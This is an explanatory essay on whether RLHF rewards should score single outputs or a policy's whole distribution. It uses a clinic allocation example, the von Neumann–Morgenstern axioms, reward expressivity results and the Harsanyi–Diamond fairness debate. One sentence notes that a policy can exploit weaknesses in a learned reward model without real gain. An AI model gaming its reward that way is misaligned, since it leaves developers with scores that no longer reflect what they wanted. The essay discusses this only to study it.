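# Should AI rewards score individual outputs or the distribution a policy produces?

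## What is the difference between scoring an output and scoring a policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. It usually gives each output a numerical reward and adjusts the model to raise the average reward. This suits much of what people want from a language model, because a correct answer is better than a wrong one whatever else the model might have answered. It does not suit goals about how often the model gives each of several answers, because no single answer can meet or fail such a goal.

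Suppose a clinic has one free appointment and two patients, A and B, with equal claims to it. They are equally ill, have waited equally long and would benefit equally. An AI assistant must reply with one name. "A" is a good output and "B" is exactly as good. One version of the assistant always replies "A"; another replies "A" half the time and "B" half the time. Many people would say that the always-A version wrongs patient B. Yet every reply that either version ever gives is a good reply, so the difference between them cannot lie in any reply. (The assistant may not answer "toss a coin". That would be a third output, with merits of its own.)

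A policy is the rule by which a model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over outputs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write it as π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, we can shorten this to π(y). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of the ones in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The clinic's assistant has only two possible outputs, so a single number, π(A), fully describes its policy.

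Someone who asks the assistant once gets one draw from this distribution, and either version could reply "A". Ten separate draws give stronger evidence of which version it is, because the always-A version gives "A" all ten times, while the even-handed version does so in about one in a thousand such trials.

### How RLHF produces a score

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. A human rater then reads a prompt with two of its responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources.

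Next, developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that puts out a single number, r(y). The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If the reward for y₁ is one point higher, the rater picks y₁ about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding five points to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards matter. If raters split evenly between "A" and "B" at the clinic, the fitted rewards are equal.

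In the last step of RLHF, a learning algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores each with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that scored well, usually with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. Another large part replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In the standard form, this check also scores one output at a time.

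Raters never see the distribution in this procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and it set the pattern for much later work. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A contractor with nine replies to the clinic's prompt might notice that all nine were "A", but could not record this in the ranking, which only orders individual replies. The reward model, too, takes in only one prompt and one reply. Most of the ranked responses also came from models at an earlier stage of training, so nobody could have judged the proportions of the policy that the rankings would help to produce, because it did not yet exist.

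The main evaluation had the same structure. Ouyang and colleagues counted how often labelers preferred a model's output to a baseline model's. In a direct comparison, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure whether answers are getting better, but it would give the always-A assistant and the even-handed one the same score on the clinic's prompt.

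### Two kinds of objective

An output-level reward is a fixed score r(y) for each output y. "Fixed" is the important word: "A" earns the same reward whether the policy gives it every time or once in a hundred. The score of a whole policy is then its expected reward,

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y),

that is, each output's reward multiplied by its probability, summed over all outputs. Across many prompts, training averages this quantity again, and the standard set-up treats the prompts as independent, so that the reward for one reply takes no account of the replies to other prompts.

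A distribution-level objective is any rule F(π) that scores the policy's whole distribution. Expected reward is a special case, in which the score is an average of fixed rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. Other rules can use the probabilities in any way. For the clinic, one possible rule is twice the smaller of the two patients' chances. This score ranges from 0, when one patient has no chance, to 1, when the chances are equal. With r(A) = r(B) = 1, expected reward and this rule compare as follows.

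| Policy | π(A) | π(B) | Expected reward J | Twice the smaller chance, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| A in 70% of replies | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 | 0.6 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

Expected reward is 1 in every row. No pair of fixed rewards makes the even split strictly best. With r(B) = 2, for example, the even split scores 1.5 and a policy of always choosing B scores 2.

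A set-level reward falls between the two because it jointly scores several outputs sampled from the same policy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward. Its model writes several distinct answers within one response, such as three possible diagnoses for a patient, and the reward is the number of those answers that appear on a list of valid ones. The motivation differs from the clinic's, where patient B wants a chance. Here, a doctor who sees fever and pain in the lower right abdomen may suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone and wants to hear about both.

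### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In decision theory, the study of how a reasoner's preferences and choices should fit together, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A policy on a fixed prompt is therefore a lottery over outputs. A mixture is a lottery made by choosing between two lotteries with fixed probabilities. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between "always A" and "always B" produces the even split. Tossing it to choose between "always A" and the even split gives A a chance of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. The standard theory treats this two-stage procedure and a single draw with a ¾ chance of A as the same lottery.

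Expected utility, the decision theorist's counterpart of expected reward, is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where the utilities come from with an example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The scale assigns Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same preferences.

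Averaging scores makes sense only if the gaps between them are meaningful, so a ranking of the outcomes is not enough. Suppose one lottery gives even chances of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. But if the scores record only the order of the outcomes, we could replace the 5 with 10, and the second lottery would then have the higher average, 5 to 3.

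In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences among lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. Four axioms are involved:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N is at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
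- Independence: if M is at least as good as L, then M mixed with any third lottery N is at least as good as L mixed with N in the same proportion.

By the theorem, a person's preferences among lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function's expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

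Independence is the axiom that matters most for the clinic, and it is easiest to grasp through a case in which people violate it. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known one in the 1950s. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and the prizes are these:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
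| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, the two options have the same prize on tickets 35 to 100, and on tickets 1 to 34 the first choice is identical to the second. Each option therefore combines a 34% chance of the part that differs with a 66% chance of the part that is shared, so independence requires the same preference both times. Preferring the safe option in the first choice means that 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). Preferring the risky option in the second means the reverse, so no utility function can satisfy both.

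The same independence axiom applies to the appointment. "A" and "B" are equally good. Mixing "A" half and half with "A" gives "always A", and mixing "B" half and half with "A" gives the even split. By independence, the two mixtures are equally good, so anyone who strictly prefers the even split violates the axiom, at least if the outcomes are simply "A gets the appointment" and "B gets the appointment".

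The theorem supports RLHF less than the similarity between J and expected utility suggests. As Lambert puts it, the theorem gives a designer licence to turn preferences into a numerical function, but it relies on assumptions that real raters may not meet. Screen layout can affect what people choose, and measured preferences need not be transitive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also start from preferences among lotteries, and derive the sizes of utilities from the gambles a person would accept. Raters in RLHF compare finished responses, and the sizes of their rewards come from how reliably people pick one response over another, which is a different quantity. Averaging those rewards over a policy's outputs therefore assumes something about how people would judge lotteries, and the comparisons don't test that assumption.

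### Before and after the draw

A lottery can be judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before the draw, or ex post, by what each person gets after it.

Under the always-A policy, patient A is certain to get the appointment and patient B has no chance of it, while under the even split each has a chance of ½. The policies therefore differ ex ante, but they are hard to tell apart ex post because either way one patient has the appointment and the other goes without. When the even split yields "A", the allocation is the same as under the always-A policy.

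If the appointment is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the patients' expected benefits are 1 and 0 under one policy and ½ and ½ under the other. The total is 1 under both, so looking at expected benefits gives us a reason to prefer the even split only if we care how they are shared as well as what they add up to.

### Goal, score and resulting policy

People arguing about rewards can easily confuse what designers want, what number they train on and what the trained model does. At the clinic, the designers' goal might be equal chances. The score they train on might be expected reward or F. The resulting policy is the value of π(A) the model ends up with.

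Even in careful work, the score can differ from the goal. Liu and colleagues describe the learned reward as a surrogate and warn that a policy can exploit its weaknesses without any real gain in alignment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. They prioritized helpfulness to the user over conflicting aims during training, but in the final evaluations they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

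The score and the resulting policy can miss the goal in less obvious ways. Suppose the clinic wants equal chances and trains on equal rewards for "A" and "B". Every policy then has the same expected reward, so a starting model that names the first-listed patient 80% of the time may well go on doing so. Now suppose that a little noise in the raters' choices leaves r(A) at 1.01 and r(B) at 1. Always choosing A scores 1.01 and the even split scores 1.005, so fully maximising the reward leads to "A" every time, although nobody wanted to favour A. Puri and colleagues observe that training for expected reward can in practice leave much of a policy's probability on single outputs. A better score doesn't guarantee the intended policy either, since training on F might stall at 70%.

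For the same reason, how often a trained model gives each answer is weak evidence of what its designers intended. The designers of an assistant that always answers "A" may have cared a great deal about B, and an assistant that splits its answers evenly may have started that way.

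## Which goals can no reward on single outputs express?

If an output-level reward scores two policies equally, it must give the same score to tossing a coin between them. The clinic's goal of equal chances requires the coin toss to score higher than either policy, so no choice of r(A) and r(B) expresses it. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the limit comes from averaging fixed rewards, whatever their values.

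### Why averaging rules out a preference for mixing

Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and a number λ between 0 and 1. With probability λ, follow π₁; otherwise, follow π₂. This mixture gives output y with probability λπ₁(y) + (1 − λ)π₂(y), so its expected reward is

J(mixture) = Σ [λπ₁(y) + (1 − λ)π₂(y)] r(y)

= λ Σ π₁(y) r(y) + (1 − λ) Σ π₂(y) r(y)

= λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂).

J is linear in π. If π₁ scores 4 and π₂ scores 8, then following π₁ a quarter of the time and π₂ the rest scores 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7. The second line of the proof depends on r(y) being the same under both policies. If the reward for "A" fell as "A" became more common, we could not split the sum this way.

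A reward on single outputs gives a mixture the weighted average of its parts' scores, so the mixture never scores higher than its best part. If the parts score the same, so does the mixture. Such a reward therefore cannot express a strict preference for mixing.

It also follows that some deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same output to the same prompt, is optimal. Every policy is a mixture of "always y" policies, each with weight π(y). Its score is therefore an average of single rewards and cannot exceed the highest of them. A policy reaches that maximum by always giving the output with the highest reward. (There is a highest, because a language model with a limit on response length has finitely many outputs.)

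GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that this is an old result in reinforcement learning, and that most standard methods aim for such a policy. They add that, with one fixed reward function, a deterministic policy is still optimal if training rewards only the best of several sampled outputs. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the result for a model choosing its next word, and concludes that every optimum is deterministic. That conclusion holds only if one word scores strictly higher than all the others. When several words tie for the top score, any mixture of them is also optimal, as at the clinic when r(A) = r(B).

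### The exact boundary

A utility function on outputs is an output-level reward, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a ranking of policies comes from some output-level reward exactly when the ranking satisfies the four axioms.

Linearity shows why any such reward respects independence. Suppose that J(M) is 2 points above J(L), and someone mixes each of them half and half with N. The gap shrinks to 1 point but M stays ahead. (Completeness and transitivity matter as well, since a group's majority preferences can run in a circle, and no numerical score reproduces a circle.)

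Most distributional goals violate the independence axiom. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this axiom once made people sceptical of the whole theorem, but they think it captures a fairly powerful intuition. They compare two equally weighted coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana.

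*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains the intuition with a choice between two coins. Suppose you prefer apples to bananas, and the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, you get chocolate whichever coin you chose. If it shows heads, one coin gives you an apple and the other a banana. The apple coin is therefore never worse and may be better. This argument is persuasive for fruit, but whether it also holds for a patient who wants to have had a chance is a moral question.

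### A coin-toss test for goals

No output-level reward can express a goal if two policies serve it equally well but tossing a fair coin between them would serve it strictly better or strictly worse. Finding one such pair is enough, so there is no need to try out candidate rewards.

| Goal | Two equally good policies | Half-and-half mixture | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in 70% of simulated survey answers | "Yes" in 60%; "yes" in 80% | "Yes" in 70% | Better |
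| Variety in poems | Always a sonnet; always a limerick | Half of each | Better |
| Equal chances at the clinic | Always A; always B | Even split | Better |
| Variance of payoff at most 20 | Always pays 0; always pays 10 | Variance of 25 | Worse |
| Unpredictability in rock-paper-scissors | Always rock; always paper | Half of each | Better |

In the survey example, a model answers as members of a population in which 70% would say "yes", and a policy is better the closer its share of "yes" answers is to 70%. Policies that say "yes" 60% and 80% of the time are equally far from the target, but choosing between them by coin toss produces "yes" exactly 70% of the time.

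In the rock-paper-scissors game in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020), the loser of each round pays the winner one forint. An opponent who knows that you always play rock will always play paper, and you lose one forint a round. Always playing paper is just as bad. If you toss a coin between rock and paper, the opponent's best reply is still paper, but it only ties with your paper, so you lose half a forint a round on average. Playing each of the three moves with equal probability reduces the average loss to zero.

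Szepesvári also considers an opponent who is certain to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. Every strategy then breaks even on average, so expected winnings give no reason to mix moves. Mixing is useful because a real opponent can adapt. Against such an opponent, the value of playing rock depends on how often you play it, and a fixed reward for rock leaves that out.

### Why variance is quadratic

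Suppose that each output y has a payoff x(y), such as the money that a piece of advice earns a user. The variance of the payoff under a policy is

Var(π) = Σ π(y) x(y)² − (Σ π(y) x(y))².

The first term is an ordinary expected reward, with x(y)² as the reward. The second term squares a weighted sum of probabilities, which expands into products such as π(A)π(B). Variance is therefore quadratic in π, whereas J only multiplies each probability by a fixed number.

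Suppose a policy chooses between two outputs with rewards of 0 and 10, and let p be the probability of the output with reward 10. The variance of the reward is 100p − (10p)² = 100p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 25 when p is ½. The expected value of any fixed pair of rewards is a straight line in p, so it cannot match the variance at all three points.

A designer might try to get round this by penalising each output for how far its payoff is from the average, with r(y) = −(x(y) − m)². If m is fixed at 5, this is a reward on single outputs, but it measures spread around 5. A policy whose payoff is always 10 would score −25 even though its payoff never varies. If m is instead the policy's own average, the reward for an output changes whenever that average does, so it no longer depends on the output alone.

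### Goals that only look distributional

A reward on single outputs can express the goal of a low error rate, even though the error rate describes the whole distribution. The error rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong outputs, so giving each wrong output a reward of −1 and every other output 0 makes J equal to minus the error rate. The same method works for average length, average cost and any other rate or average that we only want to raise or lower.

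A reward on single outputs can also express risk aversion in its standard form, E[u(x)], the expected utility of the payoff x. Suppose one policy always pays 36, while another pays 0 or 100 with equal chances. The second has the higher average payoff, 50 to 36. With u(x) = √x, the first scores 6 and the second scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the safer policy scores higher. This is still an expected reward, because each output has a fixed payoff and therefore a fixed value of √x.

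Taking the square root after averaging, rather than before, would express no risk aversion. It would rank policies by their average payoff, because a higher average always has a higher square root. Other functions of an average, such as thresholds, can change the ranking. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the goal of making some result at least 50% likely, with no credit for going higher. A reward for the result would favor making it as likely as possible, so it cannot express indifference above the threshold.

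A goal with a threshold can pass the coin-toss test and still violate independence. Suppose a company wants an error rate of at most 1% and gives no credit for going lower. Policies with error rates of 0% and 0.8% are then equally good, and so is any mixture of them, so the goal passes the test. But mixing each policy half and half with a third, whose error rate is 1.6%, gives error rates of 0.8%, which meets the threshold, and 1.2%, which does not. Independence requires these two mixtures to be equally good. The coin-toss test can therefore rule a goal out, but passing it does not show that a reward on single outputs can express the goal.

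Accuracy on attempted questions, a common way to grade a model that may decline to answer, also can't be expressed as a reward on single outputs. A policy that is always correct scores 100%, and so does one that answers correctly 1% of the time and otherwise declines. A fixed reward could match this only by giving a refusal the same reward as a correct answer. But a policy that is always wrong scores 0%, as does one that is wrong 1% of the time and otherwise declines, so a refusal would also need the same reward as a wrong answer.

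### Why the right penalty cannot enforce a cap

A cap limits something that is otherwise desirable. Suppose a support assistant can pass conversations to a human, but the company only has enough staff to handle 1% of them. All the conversations are alike, and the assistant earns a reward of 3 for passing one on and 1 for answering directly. If it passes conversations on with probability p, its expected reward is J = 1 + 2p. The best policy within the cap has p = 0.01 and scores 1.02.

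The natural way to enforce the cap is to subtract a penalty c each time the assistant passes a conversation on, which gives

J = 1 + (2 − c)p.

Passing every conversation on is optimal with a penalty of 1.9, and passing none on is optimal with a penalty of 2.1. Only a penalty of exactly 2 makes p = 0.01 optimal, but then J = 1 for every value of p, so 1% scores no better than 0% or 100%.

Szepesvári shows that whenever the best policy under a constraint has to randomise, the correct penalty makes that policy optimal along with infinitely many others, some of them deterministic. His remedy is to keep changing the penalty during training, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. Because this penalty depends on the policy's current behaviour, it is no longer an output-level reward. He simulated a choice between two actions in which the less rewarding one had to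 have a probability of at least ½. The policy settled at ½ when the penalty adjusted much faster than the policy did. When the policy adjusted much faster, as in nearly all the papers he knew that used two speeds, it kept swinging between its extremes.

A fixed penalty is more useful than the example suggests, because real conversations differ. Suppose the gain from passing a conversation to staff varies evenly between 0 and 2. With a penalty of 1.98, the assistant passes on only the conversations with gains above 1.98, which are 1% of the total. It needs no randomness, and it sends staff the cases where they help most. The designers would have to adjust the penalty if the conversations changed. A penalty cannot separate the two patients at the clinic, because their claims are equal.

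The cap also violates independence. Never passing a conversation on is better than passing on 2% of conversations, because 2% breaks the cap. Mixing each policy half and half with "never" gives rates of 0% and 1%. Both respect the cap, and 1% has the higher reward, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in a small environment with two moves. They also show that constraints violate continuity. In the support example, a policy at exactly 1% is better than "never", and one at 2% is worse. Adding any amount of the 2% policy to the 1% policy breaks the cap and makes the mixture worse than "never", so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as "never".

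Only one of these two violations, the failure of independence, creates a need to randomise. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study people who satisfy every axiom except continuity, such as someone for whom any increase in the chance of a catastrophe outweighs any ordinary benefit. No single number per output can represent this ranking, but an ordered list of numbers can, with the chance of catastrophe compared first and the ordinary benefit used only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about discounting later rewards, that some deterministic policy is still optimal.

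### Ranking policies and choosing the best one

So far, "expressing a goal" has meant ranking every policy correctly. A designer who only cares where training ends up might ask only that the desired policy be among the optimal ones. That standard is too weak, because equal rewards would meet it for any goal. At the clinic, for example, they make the even split optimal, along with every other policy.

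A more useful standard requires the desired policy to be the only optimal one. An output-level reward can meet this standard for a policy that always says "A", but never for a policy that mixes different outputs. If a policy that sometimes says "A" and sometimes says "B" is optimal, then "A" and "B" must both have the highest reward, so always saying "A" is optimal too.

A reward on single outputs can have the right optimal policy but rank other policies wrongly. Suppose designers score a policy by its average payoff minus 0.4 times the variance. With two possible outputs, whose payoffs are 0 and 10, the best policy is always choosing 10, which scores 10. Rewarding each output by its payoff, r(y) = x(y), gives the same unique optimum. But the designers' objective gives a policy that chooses each output half the time 5 − 0.4 × 25 = −5, which is worse than the 0 it gives to always choosing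 0. The simple reward gives the half-and-half policy an average of 5, which is better than always choosing 0. A model that moved gradually from always choosing 0 to always choosing 10 would therefore improve steadily under the simple reward, but would at first get worse under the designers' objective.

Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings of policies because training often fails to reach the optimum, and a ranking identifies which imperfect policies are improvements. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a grid. Specifying only the best route leaves out the fact that walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

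Abel and colleagues also define an intermediate standard, which requires only that every policy the designer names as acceptable score higher than every unacceptable one. When this standard is extended to policies that randomise, a reward on single outputs can express the goal of an error rate of at most 1%, because penalising errors ranks every policy within the limit above every policy over it. Such a reward still cannot express the goal of fair chances. If the clinic accepts any policy that gives A between 45% and 55% of the appointments, either "always A" or "always B" will score at least as well as every policy in that range.

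### Failures of memory

Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express some tasks. A Markov reward scores each step based only on the current situation and action, and sometimes the situation that follows. They find such tasks in each of three forms a designer might use to convey a task to a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of sequences of steps. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists.

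These results arise because a Markov reward has no memory, which is a different problem from the clinic's. A preference for mixing cannot be the cause, because Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies.

Spelling provides an example with the same structure as one of theirs. A response contains two words, each of which can have British or American spelling ("colour" or "color", "centre" or "center"). Either style is fine as long as it is consistent. Let b₁ and a₁ be the rewards for British and American spelling of the first word, and b₂ and a₂ the rewards for the second. If both consistent responses are to be equally good and better than both inconsistent ones, we need

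b₁ + b₂ = a₁ + a₂, with both sums greater than b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂.

But the two consistent sums have the same total as the two inconsistent ones, b₁ + b₂ + a₁ + a₂, so the consistent sums cannot both be greater than both inconsistent sums. A reward for the whole response solves this problem by giving 1 to a consistent response and 0 to an inconsistent one. The usual reward model in RLHF can do this because it reads the whole response.

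Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which axiom violations cause each kind of failure. They set out to settle the reward hypothesis, computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. If someone's preferences over lotteries of whole histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility. We can then always reward each step with the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which restricts how an earlier step can affect preferences about what follows.

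A task like the spelling example violates this fifth axiom but can satisfy the other four. In Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample, one policy ranks above another, although the two differ only in a situation that neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good.

Some goals involve both memory and averaging. In another of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose whichever value it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. An agent that cannot remember the first value cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to memory, and adding the first value to what the agent observes makes the plan possible. Rewarding a total of exactly 1 then makes the plan optimal. But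 even with perfect memory, no reward ranks all policies by their average minus a penalty for variance, because variance is still quadratic.

At the clinic, memory helps only if it extends across patients. A reward on a log of ten appointments could depend on how many went to each side. But a policy that strictly alternates between A and B, starting with A, would get full reward even though the first patient has no chance of being sent to B.

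### What more expressive objectives cost

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many situations and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Five of the 17 matter most here. A trajectory is a full sequence of situations and actions, which for a language model means the prompt and every word of the response.

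| Way of specifying an objective | How it ranks policies | Can it put the even split first? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Average total of rewards for single steps | No |
| Functions of trajectories | Average of a score for each whole trajectory | No |
| Regularised RL | Markov rewards, minus a cost that depends on the policy's probabilities for its next action | Yes |
| Functions of trajectory lotteries | Any score for the whole distribution of trajectories | Yes |
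| Policy orderings | A ranking that the designer states directly | Yes |

An output-level reward is a function of trajectories, and a distribution-level objective F(π) is a function of trajectory lotteries. Functions of trajectories can express every ranking that Markov rewards can, and more, because they can depend on earlier steps. Regularised RL can express some rankings that functions of trajectories cannot, such as favouring the even split, because it can penalise a policy based on its probabilities. But its rewards are still Markov, so functions of trajectories can also express some rankings that it cannot. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on the policy's probabilities, so standard RLHF does not maximise J alone.

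Functions of trajectory lotteries can express every goal that regularised RL or functions of trajectories can. Policy orderings can, by definition, express every goal that any of the 17 formalisms can, including rankings like "safety first" that no single number can represent.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general, although they did not measure the trade-off between expressiveness and practicality. Designers could express everything that functions of trajectory lotteries can by combining several Markov rewards, but the proof uses a separate reward for every possible step from one situation to another. A policy ordering is even harder to use because someone has to rank the policies.

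We can estimate J by scoring replies one at a time and averaging the scores, but this does not work for a score such as twice the smaller of the two patients' chances. A single reply names one patient, so the other patient's share is zero and the score is 0. The average over a million replies scored this way is also 0, even for an even policy whose true score is 1. GX-Chen and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of objectives that apply a curved function to an average, since simple sampling gives no unbiased estimate of the direction in which to adjust the policy.

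Subramani and colleagues also question whether the extra expressive power is useful. If there are finitely many trajectories and policies matter only through the trajectories they produce, then any ranking of policies that functions of trajectories cannot express must violate continuity or independence. If reasonable preferences always satisfy both axioms, designers gain little from a more expressive objective. Preferring the even split at the clinic violates independence, so the case for scoring whole distributions there depends on whether it can be reasonable to prefer a fair chance to either of two equally good certainties.

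## Why might a coin toss be better than either of its results?

Economists and philosophers have debated this question since the 1960s, often using cases almost identical to the clinic's. The debate began with an objection to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who applied expected utility to the choices of a whole society. His premises imply that a fair toss between two equal claimants is worth exactly as much to society as giving the good to either one.

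### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a way for society to rank lotteries from the preferences of its members. The lotteries are over social states, which describe how everyone fares, such as "A has the appointment and B goes without". Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

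- Each person's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. ("Society" means whoever ranks the lotteries on everyone's behalf.)
- The Pareto condition holds: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

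It follows that society's utility for a lottery is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

with positive weights and possibly an added constant.

To see why, suppose the clinic might have no appointments, one or two, and that each patient gets a utility of 1 from an appointment and 0 from going without. Write W(1, 0) for society's utility when only A sees a doctor. Now compare two coin tosses. One decides between seeing only A and seeing only B, and the other between seeing both patients and seeing neither. Each patient has a ½ chance either way, so both patients are indifferent. By the Pareto condition society is indifferent too, even though the second toss always leaves the patients equal. Since society maximises expected utility,

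½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0).

The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set W(0, 0) to 0. That leaves W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), which means the value of helping both patients is exactly the sum of the values of helping each one alone.

The general proof works the same way. The Pareto condition makes society's utility depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and by the second premise it averages society's utility in the same way. A function that averages this way for every mixture must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The strict part of the Pareto condition then requires the weights to be positive.

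The theorem does not determine the weights, which need not be equal. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that when people form their own estimates and disagree, as they do about a horse race, the theorem's premises can contradict each other. A fair coin avoids this problem because everyone agrees on its odds.

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise people's total or average well-being. The economist Amartya Sen replied that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Their utility then rises more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. That may show only that they like gambling, rather than that the second $500 would do them more good than the first. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark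 debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) summarises the complaint that even if overall good is a sum of these utilities, utilitarianism does not follow without a link between them and well-being. This dispute does not need to be settled here, because the clinic's patients are alike in every relevant way. The objection that matters in their case is to adding up the utilities.

### Diamond's example

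Diamond (1967) made that objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, using a case with the same structure as the clinic's. As Epstein and Segal (1992) describe it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Expected utilities add up to the same total either way, so Harsanyi's society is indifferent. Diamond thought society should prefer the toss because it gives B a fair chance.

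His preference is consistent with two of the three premises. The Pareto condition does not apply, because A prefers to have the good outright and B prefers the toss. Individual attitudes to risk don't have to change either, since each citizen can value a ½ chance of the good at exactly ½. His preference conflicts only with expected utility for society, and specifically with the independence axiom. Society's ranking can still be complete, transitive and continuous.

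*Randomization and Fairness*, a set of lecture slides by Segal, includes two questions that show the conflict. In the first, you have won one ticket to Hawaii and have two children, whom you love equally and who both want to go. Is it a good idea to toss a coin? In the second, a game-show host names one of two counties, Northchester or Southchester, and then tosses a coin. On heads, a charity gives $1 million to that county's schools, and on tails, you win whatever is in a locked box. If you don't care which county gets the money, should you care which one the host names?

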